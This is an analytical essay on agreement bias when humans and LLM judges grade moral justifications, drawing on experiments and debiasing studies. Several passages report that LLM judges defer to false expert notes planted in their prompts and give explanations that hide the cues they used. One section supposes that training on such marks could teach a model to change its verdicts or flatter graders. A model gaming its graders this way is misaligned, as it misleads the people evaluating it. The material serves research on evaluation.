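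Fallacy oversight is not quite belief bias. A judge may miss a broken step because it accepts the conclusion or because it reads carelessly. A careless judge would also miss the same error in an argument for a conclusion it rejects, so separating these explanations requires the same flaw in arguments for both kinds of conclusion, as in the 1983 experiments.

An example from *LogicGraph* (2026) suggests how a judge might miss a flaw. A model had to derive a conclusion from stated facts and rules, but it left out a rule that one step depended on. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to judges supplying the missing rule themselves when the step sounds plausible, much as sympathetic human readers add a reasonable premise to an argument they like. If an LLM judge fills gaps more readily in arguments for verdicts it accepts, it will show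 an agreement effect even with the same instructions and the same amount of reasoning for both sides.

A justification can also influence the verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to decide whether answers to questions about images were correct, showing the answers with or without an explanation. Adding a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 points for right ones. The judges' decision criterion moved by 0.39 towards acceptance, while average d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed.

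Accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the models also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the additional wrong answers they accepted. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and became slightly better at rejecting wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. Newer or more capable models may resist this effect, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

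### Prior cues and unreliable explanations

LLM judges also follow opinions included in their prompts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI system had completed a task. The researchers added a false claim to the prompt that an expert had reviewed the work and found that it succeeded, if the judge had earlier failed it, or that it failed, if the judge had passed it. This overturned up to 40 per cent of the judges' correct decisions.

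More checking didn't prevent this. In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude models' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct decisions. A note stating that there was a fault had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for a fault.

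A grading prompt that says experts consider an act wrong could lead a judge to mark down a justification defending it, regardless of how the judge would assess the act itself. Including an earlier score in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges whose prompts contained a previous score for the text. It tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on only one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

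A judge's explanation may not reveal any of this. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had LLM judges compare the same summaries under different source labels, which were either true, swapped, or replaced with a credible but uninformative badge. Both the judges' rankings and their explanations shifted towards the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that judges relied on cues that their explanations did not acknowledge. The cues influenced judges more, and judges mentioned them less, on a set of creative, subjective tasks than on factual ones. Moral justifications are probably closer to the subjective tasks. A judge that marks down a justification because it disagrees with the verdict could therefore give a different, plausible reason, such as a weak second paragraph. The evaluator would have to compare the judge's marks across justifications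 to find the bias.

### What a test on moral arguments would need

A model that is almost equally accurate on syllogisms whether logic and belief agree or conflict could still be as biased as a person when it judges moral arguments. Suppose an LLM judge's criterion shifts by 0.66, as Hubeny and colleagues found in people judging political headlines, and its d′ on syllogisms is 5, so it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be only about 1.3 points higher when logic and belief agree than when they conflict, close to the gaps Poddar and colleagues measured in their strongest models. On moral arguments hard enough to lower its d′ to 1, the gap would be about 23 points, the same as for a human grader with that d′ and shift.

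A small gap on syllogisms may also mean only that a model has learned to ignore their content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system built for a contest that scored entrants on their validity judgments and on how much content affected them. The system reduces each syllogism to its abstract structure, which makes the effect of content substantially smaller while keeping accuracy high. This works because validity depends only on form. But judging how strongly "the money would buy mosquito nets" supports a verdict about phones requires some information about mosquito nets, so a model can't ignore the content that might trigger the bias.

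A grader's accuracy on unaltered answers doesn't guarantee that it will resist bias either. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, identified biases in seven small models, then rewrote the worse of two answers to appeal to those biases. The models' error rates rose most in mathematics, by about 11 points on average, although they had originally made the fewest mistakes there.

A better test would use moral justifications for opposite verdicts, some with known flaws, and would be hard enough that the model makes a fair number of mistakes. The researchers would first ask the model for its own verdict on each issue, in separate conversations without arguments, because an argument in the prompt could change the answer. They would ask several times, since a model that answers "wrong" in six conversations out of ten has no firm opinion that could bias it. The model would then assess each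 justification alone, and the researchers would compare its d′ and criterion for verdicts it accepts and verdicts it rejects, as they would for a human grader.

The justifications for the two sides would also have to be equally good. Otherwise, a judge that accepts the better-supported verdict would look biased even if it marked correctly. One solution is to reuse the same sentences with opposite conclusions, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did with human participants. Another is to give each justification to models that disagree about the verdict and compare their marks, which measures the agreement effect directly. Such models may be hard to find on many issues if models from different companies agree as closely as the judges of legal reasoning did.

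## What happens when justifications are scored apart from verdicts

The most direct evidence on how people grade a model's moral reasoning comes from an experiment with planted errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 American online workers each saw a single item consisting of a picture, a short description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the consensus label that annotators gave the situation in the MORALISE benchmark, and half contradicted it.

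### Errors that people report and miss

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it unchanged and inserted one error into the rest. For an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on. For a contradiction, they reversed the main claim of one step so that it conflicted with another. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated how far they agreed with the verdict. The table gives the percentage who reported an error.

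| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 31 | 48 |
| Hallucination | 51 | 78 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict differed from the label, even in reasoning that had no errors. When the verdict matched the label, they missed 45 per cent of the contradictions in the reasoning.

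Park and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, but their percentages for clean reasoning and contradictions let us calculate both. A hit here is a correct report of an error, so a positive c means that people are reluctant to report errors. For matching verdicts, d′ is about 1.9 and c about 0.8, compared with about 1.5 and −0.15 for contradicting verdicts. The criterion c moved by almost one standard deviation, more than the 0.66 that Hubeny and colleagues found for political headlines.

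The difference in d′ is much less secure. Each figure in the table comes from about 100 people, so the 4 per cent represents roughly four. If eight had reported an error, d′ would be 1.5 for both kinds of verdict. Subtracting false alarms from hits gives 51 points for matching verdicts and 55 for contradicting ones, so which group did better depends on the measure. The verdict seems to have affected how readily people reported an error much more than how well they could find one.

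The label was a good guide to participants' own opinions on average, but it did not measure them directly. People who read clean reasoning agreed with matching verdicts at 5.86 on a seven-point scale and with contradicting verdicts at 2.54. Some people in each group must have held the opposite view, so the table probably understates the difference between graders who accept a verdict and those who reject it. Each person also saw only one item, so nobody can calculate an individual's d′, and pooling people who differ in leniency can distort the group's d′.

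Some of the 27 per cent may also have had a fair reason to report an error in clean reasoning, because the question covered factual errors and they may have doubted a premise. Two annotators had checked the clean reasoning for omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, but this doesn't guarantee that every moral premise was acceptable. Reasoning for a verdict that most people reject may be harder to write well. Some of the 82 per cent may likewise have objected to a premise without noticing the contradiction.

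People also agreed less with a verdict when the reasoning for it was bad. Among those who read a matching verdict, average agreement was 5.86 after clean reasoning and 4.62 after reasoning with a contradiction. This makes the negative correlation (−0.29) between agreeing with a verdict and reporting an error hard to interpret. Participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have lowered their agreement. The comparison between matching and contradicting verdicts is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which verdict each person saw.

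The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. People reported errors 50 per cent of the time when it was full of words like "might" and "perhaps", and 41 per cent of the time when it used phrases like "without doubt". Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. A model that writes confidently may therefore get better marks for reasoning from graders on both sides.

### Model judges and missing steps

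Park and colleagues gave the same error-finding task to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models found 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions and 50 to 88 per cent of the hallucinations, but only 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions. These figures combine matching and contradicting verdicts, so they can't show whether the models' own stance affected their reports, as it might for any LLM judge.

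The wording of the prompt strongly affected how well the judge detected omissions. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judge reported one in 31 per cent of the texts with an omission and in 20 per cent of the clean ones, a d′ of about 0.3. When the prompt defined the three kinds of error, the judge caught 79 per cent of omissions at the same false alarm rate, a d′ of about 1.6. Telling the judge to look for missing premises raised this to 90 per cent, but it then reported errors in half of the clean texts. Its d′ fell to about 1.3, so it caught more omissions only because it reported errors more readily.

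Omissions were also the most common error in the six models' own reasoning. People are poor at finding them, perhaps because they fill in the missing step without noticing. From the table, d′ for omissions is about 1.3 when the verdict matches and 0.6 when it doesn't. A shift in leniency changes more decisions when d′ is low, so graders' opinions probably have the most influence on the flaw that models produce most often.

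### How a verdict can enter current schemes

Participants in this experiment gave a single yes-or-no answer about the whole text. Evaluators of moral reasoning usually ask for more detailed judgments, which a rater's opinion of the verdict could influence less.

*MoReBench* divides the judgment into many small ones. Each scenario has 20 to 49 criteria, which experts weighted from −3 to 3. An LLM judge decides whether the model's reasoning meets each criterion, and the weights determine how much each one counts toward the total. The verdict hardly matters for most criteria. For example, a judge can check whether reasoning about an AI chess tutor considers the risk to students' independent thinking without deciding whether students should use one.

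However, about 24 per cent of the criteria concern the outcome, and some of these assess whether the model's advice is harmful or illegal. If a user asks whether to help a dying relative end their life, people who disagree about the verdict will also disagree about which advice is harmful. The score then depends on the expert's opinion of the verdict, even if the judge applying the criterion is perfectly unbiased.

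Other outcome criteria require the response to help the user act. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32 per cent of these, and in its reasoning it often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. A model may therefore lose marks for answering that neither option is clearly right, whichever option the graders prefer.

*MoReBench* tested whether its criteria favour one conclusion. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant.

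This test could hardly have detected a bias in the criteria towards the conclusions their writers favour. Suppose the criteria for every case give an extra 0.1 to the writer's favoured conclusion. Because the conclusions were random, each group of experts would argue for the favoured conclusion in about half of the cases, and the groups' average scores would be equal despite the bias. A better test would compare scores for reasoning that supports conclusions the criteria writers accept with scores for reasoning that supports conclusions they reject.

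Henselmans and colleagues published a protocol in September 2026 that lets a model reach any verdict and then questions the model about its argument. An LLM judge first classifies the argument, for example as an argument from consequences, and adapts the standard critical questions about that kind of argument to the case. A model that opposes replacing a phone because the money could do more good elsewhere might have to explain how likely that good is. Two LLM judges then score the model's answers on Govier's criteria (acceptability, relevance and grounds) and decide whether the defence as a whole sufficiently addresses the questions.

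Nine models answered questions about 200 ambiguous dilemmas, and no common type of argument was much harder to defend than the others. This is some evidence that the protocol treats different moral theories evenly, but it doesn't show that it treats opposite verdicts evenly.

Judges' opinions of the verdict could still affect their marks for acceptability and grounds. A judge who thinks a conclusion absurd will probably want stronger reasons before calling the grounds adequate. Nearly every defence passed on relevance, and most failures were on grounds or sufficiency, the criteria that seem most open to this influence.

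The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed. But only about 18 per cent of the defences failed, so two judges who each failed 18 per cent at random would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not show that the verdicts had no effect on the scores, because both judges may reject the same verdicts. Each judge also scored all aspects of a defence together, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that one overall impression may have influenced all the scores.

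A model can also lose marks by conceding a point. Defences with low marks contained more words like "might" and "perhaps", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55 per cent of cases, mostly because its defence was insufficient as a whole. The protocol can't distinguish conceding a good objection from avoiding the question. A model that says replacing a phone is wrong, then admits that it may be fine when the old one is failing, could lose marks for a sensible answer.

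In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind went further and used marks for arguments to train a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. The model wrote eight answers for each dilemma under each of five moral theories. It then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and answers that won more comparisons earned more reward.

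The prompt for these comparisons covers 15 aspects of an argument. Several concern logic, but others concern whether the audience would find the argument persuasive and accept its framing. Only the model's overall preference affects the reward. If two answers reach different verdicts, nothing in this set-up prevents the model from preferring the one it agrees with.

Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, it changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3 per cent. It also used "must" and "should" more often. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent, and it accepted a user's framing of a personal problem slightly more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict. None of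 these measures shows whether the model's verdicts moved towards those it favoured as a judge. The team also trained only one small model, once in each set-up.

They checked the judge against people's ratings of 15,000 pairs of arguments. When its choice didn't depend on the order of the pair, it chose the higher-rated argument 78.5 per cent of the time. But people usually give higher ratings to arguments they agree with, and if these raters did, a judge that matches their ratings may share their bias.

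### A ranking that depends on the graders

Suppose a panel marks the justifications of two models out of ten. Model A's justifications deserve 6.0 on average and Model B's deserve 6.4. Every grader adds 0.75 to a justification when they accept its verdict and takes off 0.75 when they reject it, which makes the agreement effect 1.5 points. If q is the quality of a model's justifications and p is the share of graders who accept its verdicts, then:

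average mark = q + 0.75(2p − 1)

| Model | Quality | Graders who accept its verdicts | Effect of agreement | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 80% | +0.45 | 6.45 |
| B | 6.4 | 40% | −0.15 | 6.25 |

Model A ranks higher although its justifications are worse. At these acceptance rates, the ranking is wrong whenever graders add more than 0.5 for a verdict they accept and subtract the same amount for one they reject. On a different panel, where 40 per cent accept A's verdicts and 80 per cent accept B's, A would score 5.85 and B 6.85.

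An agreement effect of 1.5 points is realistic for people with fairly firm opinions. When the ratings in Deans-Browne and colleagues' study of political arguments are converted to a scale from 1 to 10, a 1.5-point difference corresponds to readers about two and a half points apart on the study's seven-point belief scale.

More graders would not correct the ranking. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference in means with 1,000 marks per model is about 0.09, so Model A's lead of 0.2 would look statistically reliable.

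The same formula applies to a single LLM judge that adds and subtracts the same amounts, with p as the share of a model's verdicts that the judge accepts. This share may be high for a model from the judge's own developer, because the two probably had similar training. An evaluator might then conclude that the developer's models argue better, when mostly they just agree with the judge more often.

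Suppose that neither model makes any errors, and that graders who accept or reject a verdict behave like participants in the planted-error experiment who saw a matching or a contradicting one. With the shares in the table, graders would report errors in about 9 per cent of Model A's justifications and 18 per cent of Model B's. Even if Model A contradicted itself in one of every six justifications, graders would still report fewer errors in its justifications than in B's, which have none.

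This example assumes that the quality of a justification doesn't affect how likely graders are to accept its verdict. That is not quite true, because a contradiction also makes people less sure of the verdict. The example also assumes that an evaluator's graders resemble the experiment's participants, but graders would probably be better trained and read more carefully. Smaller differences in reported errors could still mislead an evaluator who treats them as a direct measure of careful reasoning.

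### Training on marks for justifications

Using these marks as a reward encourages a model to change its verdicts. If a model switches from a verdict that 40 per cent of graders accept to one that 80 per cent accept, and argues equally well, its average mark rises by 0.6. To gain as much without changing its verdict, Model B would have to improve its justifications from 6.4 to 7.0, which is probably much harder. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a higher reward.

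The pressure is stronger if answers to the same dilemma compete with one another, as they did at Google DeepMind. For example, a judge might accept the verdict in four of eight answers and reject the opposite verdict in the other four. If it adds 0.75 to the marks of the first group and subtracts 0.75 from those of the second, and the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, the verdict accounts for about 69 per cent of the variation in the marks. The model would then learn mostly which verdict to reach and less about how to argue for it. This would not happen if all eight answers reached the same verdict, which is more likely on easy questions than on contested ones.

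When graders are divided, a model may score best by giving a verdict vague enough for everyone to accept. If the prompt reveals the grader's opinion, it may score best by agreeing. There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. The Gemma model sided with whoever told the story about as often after training as before (44 and 45 per cent), although it became more willing to accept the user's framing. Its judge was a copy of itself, not a user with an opinion to please, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people's marks would teach a model to flatter them.

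A developer might not notice the change, because the marks would go up, the reasoning would read well, and consistency checks might also improve, as they did for the Gemma model. The developer would have to compare the model's verdicts before and after training to detect it, and might not think to do so if they set out to measure only justifications.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues suspect that training has already taught models to sound morally mature. They had an LLM judge sort more than 600 answers from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86 per cent of the answers were in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for human adults. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered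 more typical of a lower stage.

If that is right, grading only the justification would give such models good marks and miss the problem. But the evidence for the researchers' explanation is weak. They did not compare the same model before and after training, and the type of training made no reliable difference to a model's average stage. It is also unclear what makes a choice "low-stage", because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices. In one of his best-known dilemmas, they can argue for or against stealing a drug to save a dying wife.

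### When a model's views are better than its graders'

Suppose it is wrong to replace a phone that still works, but only 10 per cent of graders think so. With the same adjustment of 0.75, a justification for this verdict loses 0.6 on average, and a justification for the opposite verdict gains 0.6. A model with the better moral view would need arguments 1.2 points better to get the same mark as a model with the opposite view. Training the model on these marks might teach it to give up the better view.

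Many evaluators turned to justifications because they did not want to treat the majority's verdict as the right answer. Because of the agreement effect, the majority's verdict still influences the scores, but unnoticed. In a society that accepted slavery, a panel of ordinary citizens would probably have given low marks to good arguments for abolition while believing they were marking the reasoning.

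Unpopular moral views may be wrong more often than right, and a model with strange views might be dangerous. These may be good reasons to grade verdicts as well as justifications. An evaluator who grades verdicts openly has to say which ones are acceptable and why, so other people can object, whereas a small penalty hidden in the marks for reasoning escapes this kind of criticism. The hidden penalty also lowers the marks of good and bad arguments for an unpopular view alike, although the good ones are most worth a grader's time.

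Nobody yet knows how to tell when a model's moral views are better than people's. Reading its arguments fairly is one of the few ways people could find out, but people are likely to read them least fairly when they strongly disagree.

### What the marks can still show

Graders' opinions matter much less when all the justifications defend the same verdict, since even people who reject that verdict can rank them roughly correctly. A developer could therefore use graders' scores to choose the best of several justifications for one verdict, although the scores might still favour a confident tone.

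Large score differences between models are also informative. If graders add or subtract at most 0.75 points for agreeing or disagreeing with a verdict, agreement alone can't explain a gap of more than 1.5 points, whoever is on the panel. Smaller gaps can be informative if the evaluator knows that about the same share of graders accept each model's verdicts.

Knowing whether a grader accepts the verdict also helps. Suppose half of a batch of justifications contain a contradiction, and graders who accept or reject the verdict report errors at the rates in the planted-error experiment. The table gives the probability that a justification contains a contradiction, given one grader's report.

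| Grader | Reports an error | Reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the verdict | 93% | 32% |
| Rejects the verdict | 75% | 20% |

An error report means more from someone who accepts the verdict, because such people rarely find fault with clean reasoning. Someone who rejects the verdict and still finds no error gives better evidence that the reasoning is clean. The 93 per cent depends on the four or so participants who reported an error in clean reasoning whose verdict they accepted. If there had been eight, the figure would have fallen to 87 per cent. An evaluator who keeps only the average mark can't tell whether the graders who reported an error accepted the verdict.

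## Ways to reduce the effect or measure it

An evaluator can try to make graders fairer, or just measure how much their opinions affect the marks. Psychologists have mostly tested ways of making people fairer, using syllogisms and summaries of research rather than moral arguments. To measure the effect, an evaluator needs little from graders except their own verdicts.

### Instructions to ignore the verdict

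The easiest remedy is to tell graders to judge the reasoning and disregard the verdict. The students in the 1983 experiments received similar instructions, but their beliefs still influenced their judgments. Newstead and colleagues had more success in 1992 with extra instructions emphasizing that a valid conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises.

*Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports three experiments that followed up this result. In the first, participants still favoured believable conclusions despite instructions that emphasised logical necessity. The second used the exact 1992 instructions, and belief still had a significant effect. The third used detailed instructions that did not mention logical necessity, and the effect of belief shrank. The paper concludes that detailed instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. These results make it hard to tell what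 a grading instruction should contain, because the version that worked in 1994 left out logical necessity, which seemed to be what worked in 1992.

Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, note that earlier attempts to reduce the bias often failed and that the successful ones did not replicate. They suspect that the wording of the task is part of the problem. Subtle changes to their instructions made participants much more accurate. But people can become more accurate and still favour conclusions they believe, so an evaluator who adopts a new wording should also check that the agreement effect has shrunk.

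The way people answer may affect belief bias more than the instructions they get. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009), participants learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are a better guide than small ones, and then assessed the strength of everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they justified their assessments in writing, but remained when they used a rating scale. A further instruction, meant to help people reason without regard to context, did not reduce the bias. This is a reason to have graders write an assessment before giving a mark, although the study doesn't show that a mark given afterwards would be fair.

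### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated a 1979 experiment on capital punishment in which students preferred whichever study supported their view. One group was told to be fair and impartial, and was as biased as the original students, according to Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017). Another group was told to imagine, while assessing each study's method, that its results had pointed the other way. These participants did not rate the studies that agreed with them more highly. Each group had only 40 people, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed. But considering the opposite also worked better than asking for fairness in a second experiment, in which participants tested their impressions of someone's personality.

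Telling people to be fair probably does little because they think they already are. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to check.

The strategy is harder to apply to moral arguments. A study's method is the same whatever its results, but the premises of the phone argument would make no sense as reasons for the opposite verdict. To judge validity, a grader can instead consider an argument of the same form whose verdict they accept, for example: risking a stranger's life for fun is wrong; racing through a village at night is risking a stranger's life for fun; therefore racing through a village at night is wrong. Anyone who accepts this inference must also accept the one about phones. Argument strength allows no such simple substitution, because two everyday arguments on different subjects are rarely equally strong.

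Considering the opposite may also work simply by making people's answers more moderate, a possibility described in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* In the earlier example, the justifications of Models A and B deserve 6.0 and 6.4 but receive 6.45 and 6.25. If graders moved every mark halfway towards 5.5, the agreement effect would fall from 1.5 points to 0.75, but Model A would still lead by 0.1 points because the gap in marks due to quality would also halve. An evaluator should therefore compare the agreement effect with the gap between marks for good and flawed justifications.

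When considering an opposing view, graders should probably look for reasons they themselves find plausible rather than imagine a typical opponent. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker ran three experiments with 2,734 people, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Does “putting yourself in the shoes of others” reduce attitude change?* (2019). Participants who took an opponent's perspective while thinking of arguments for the opposing view became less receptive to it. The researchers attribute this to participants coming up with arguments that clashed with their own values. The experiments measured openness to a view, not how people mark arguments. Wang (2013), in *Individual Difference and Debiasing Strategies in Thinking Biases and Attitude Polarization*, found some contrary evidence that viewing arguments from the opposite perspective can make attitudes less polarized.

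### Prompts to think analytically

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, tested whether a warm-up exercise would reduce the bias. For three experiments, they recruited 605, 870 and 824 Americans, all supporters or opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Each participant read an article about a study of whether the law had improved young adults' access to health care. The articles differed only in the study's result. Participants then rated the study on a seven-point scale, on questions such as whether the evidence was convincing.

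Some participants solved 11 short problems in scientific reasoning before they read the article, and a control group solved them afterwards. In the third experiment, another group solved the problems first and was also told to apply the same skills to the article. The table shows the average rating for welcome results minus the average for unwelcome ones.

| Experiment | Control group | Problems first | Problems first, with instructions |
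|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that the problems reduced the bias only when participants were also told to use their skills. The evidence for the instructions is one comparison, in which the bias was 0.39 in the group with both the problems and the instructions and 0.83 in the comparison group, so nearly half of the bias remained. The group that got the problems without the instructions scored 0.49, which is so close to 0.39 that the difference could easily be chance.

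In the second and third experiments, participants also had to pick the best criticism of the study from three options. Those who had solved the problems first did better, with 81 per cent correct against 73 in the second experiment and 77 against 69 in the third. Whether participants liked the study's result made no detectable difference to their choice, although the same people rated unwelcome studies lower. Specific questions may therefore protect human graders from this bias, just as defining the kinds of error helped an LLM judge find missing steps in *Critical or Compliant?*. But finding a flaw unaided is harder than choosing one from a list, and graders may search less hard when they like the verdict.

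### Asking graders whether they were fair

Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, gave 1,014 people 16 everyday scenarios. In one, a professor evaluates a job candidate she knows and likes, who has an average publication record. About half the participants predicted how they would judge such cases themselves, and the others predicted how someone else would. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive numbers mean that the judgment follows the person's existing opinion, predictions averaged 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for the participants themselves.

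The difference between the bias people predicted in others and in themselves was largest among those who believed most strongly that bias is common. Teaching graders about myside bias might therefore make them more suspicious of their colleagues without making them doubt themselves. In another of Wang and Jeon's experiments, participants made predictions about themselves and another person side by side, and the difference disappeared because they thought the other person less biased, not because they admitted to more bias of their own.

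Participants only made predictions, so the study can't show how biased they really were. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* tested actual judgments for outcome bias, a related tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out. Participants who agreed that the outcome should not count still let it affect their ratings. A grader may sincerely report having ignored the verdict, but the evaluator can't take this as evidence that the marks are fair.

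### Hiding the verdict

Deleting the verdict before graders read the justification usually wouldn't hide it, because they could infer it from the reasons. Anyone who reads the two premises of the phone argument can supply the conclusion, and "the money would buy mosquito nets" is clearly a reason against buying a new phone. Graders also need the verdict for some of their work, since they can't judge whether a conclusion follows, or which step towards it is missing, without knowing what it is.

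Hiding the verdict could work better for a justification that weighs both sides. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment, for example, inconsistent arguments for opposite conclusions used essentially the same sentences, so readers would not have learned much about the conclusion from the sentences alone.

An evaluator can find out how well the verdict is hidden by asking graders to guess it. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and a share r of graders guess correctly. If graders react to the verdict they guess as strongly as to one they read, then:

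agreement effect with the verdict hidden = (2r − 1) × agreement effect with the verdict shown

If 90 per cent guess correctly, an effect of 1.5 points falls only to 1.2. If 60 per cent do, it falls to 0.3.

It may be easier to hide the verdict from graders if each sees only part of the argument. One grader could check the inference with letters in place of the subject matter. Others could rate single premises, mixed with premises from unrelated arguments. Someone who reads only that mosquito nets prevent deaths from malaria won't suspect a verdict about phones. However, moral premises reveal more about the verdict than factual ones do. With this method, nobody judges how strongly the premises together support the verdict, which is the main question for most everyday arguments.

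### Balancing the justifications or the graders

Evaluators can also cancel out the bias, for example by having each model justify both verdicts on every dilemma and having the same grader score both justifications. If the grader adds 0.75 to the mark for the verdict they agree with and subtracts 0.75 from the other, the average of the two marks is still right. Models A and B would then get 6.0 and 6.4 from any panel.

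The two justifications in a pair may not be equally good, so a grader who prefers one may be marking correctly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), four models argued both for and against positions they held. An LLM judge tended to rate the arguments against a model's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Comparing graders with opposite views solves this problem. Suppose the justification for "wrong" is really 0.5 points better than the one for "not wrong", and the agreement effect is 1.5 points. A grader who accepts "wrong" will then score the justification for "wrong" 2 points higher than the other, and a grader who accepts "not wrong" will score it 1 point lower. Half the difference between +2 and −1 is the agreement effect, 1.5, and their average is the real difference in quality, 0.5.

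Graders should score the two justifications separately, because a grader forced to choose between opposite verdicts could pick the one they agree with. A more basic limitation is that paired justifications measure how well a model argues for an assigned verdict. A model could argue well for assigned verdicts and still have poor reasons for the verdicts it reaches itself.

If models choose their own verdicts, the evaluator can balance the panel so that half the graders accept each verdict and half reject it. The evaluator has to do this for every issue, because a panel evenly divided on abortion may be almost unanimous about phones. Balancing the panel cancels the bias only if supporters raise scores as much as opponents lower them. If mild supporters add 0.25 points and firm opponents subtract 1.25, the panel's average score is still 0.5 points too low.

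Balance is harder to achieve with LLM judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies for reducing their biases, including swapping the order of two answers, scoring against a rubric and taking a majority vote among three verdicts from one model. Such a vote can't balance a panel if the model takes the same side each time. The study covered biases related to position, length, formatting and which model wrote the answer, but not a judge's bias toward conclusions it agrees with. The most successful strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, but those preferences may be biased too.

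### Estimating the effect from graders' own verdicts

An evaluator who can't balance the panel beforehand can correct for the imbalance afterwards if each grader states a verdict on every issue, and how firmly they hold it, before reading any justifications. If graders stated their verdicts after reading, a bad justification might already have turned them against its verdict, and their low mark would look like bias. Asking first probably does little harm, since the order made no apparent difference in the experiment that Hedrih describes.

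The evaluator then calculates one average for graders who accept a verdict and another for those who reject it, and gives the two averages equal weight. The table shows this calculation for Models A and B.

| Model | Average from graders who accept | Average from graders who reject | Average of all marks | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.75 | 5.25 | 6.45 | 6.0 |
| B | 7.15 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 6.4 |

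Averaging the two groups equally puts Model B ahead, as it should be. The agreement effect is the 1.5-point difference between the groups, which is the same for both models. The correction makes the comparison slightly less precise, because it gives a lot of weight to the few graders who reject Model A's verdicts. With 1,000 marks per model and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference between the models rises from about 0.09 to 0.10.

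If graders score different justifications, some may also be harsher than others in general. A regression can allow for this:

mark = q + g + a × s

Here q is the quality of the model's justifications, g is how lenient the grader usually is, and s is 1 if the grader accepts the verdict and −1 if they reject it. The agreement effect is 2a. To separate leniency from agreement, the evaluator needs each grader to score justifications both for verdicts they accept and for verdicts they reject.

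This correction assumes that agreement changes the mark by the same amount for good and bad justifications. Deans-Browne and colleagues found roughly this pattern in short political arguments. The assumption would fail near the top of the scale, where a grader can't add 0.75 to a justification that already deserves 9.8.

The correction also assumes that the effect is symmetric. If graders added 0.5 for verdicts they accept and subtracted 1.0 for verdicts they reject, both models' corrected scores would be 0.25 too low, at 5.75 and 6.15. The ranking would still be right, unless the asymmetry differed between the two models' verdicts.

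A third assumption is that graders can tell better justifications from worse ones equally well whether or not they accept the verdict. If those who reject a verdict noticed only half of the quality difference between the models, the corrected gap would be 0.3 instead of 0.4. The evidence is mixed. In everyday political arguments, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that discrimination improved with the strength of people's beliefs, whereas reflective people judging syllogisms discriminated less well when they believed the conclusion. Planting errors in the justifications would show whether the assumption holds for a particular panel.

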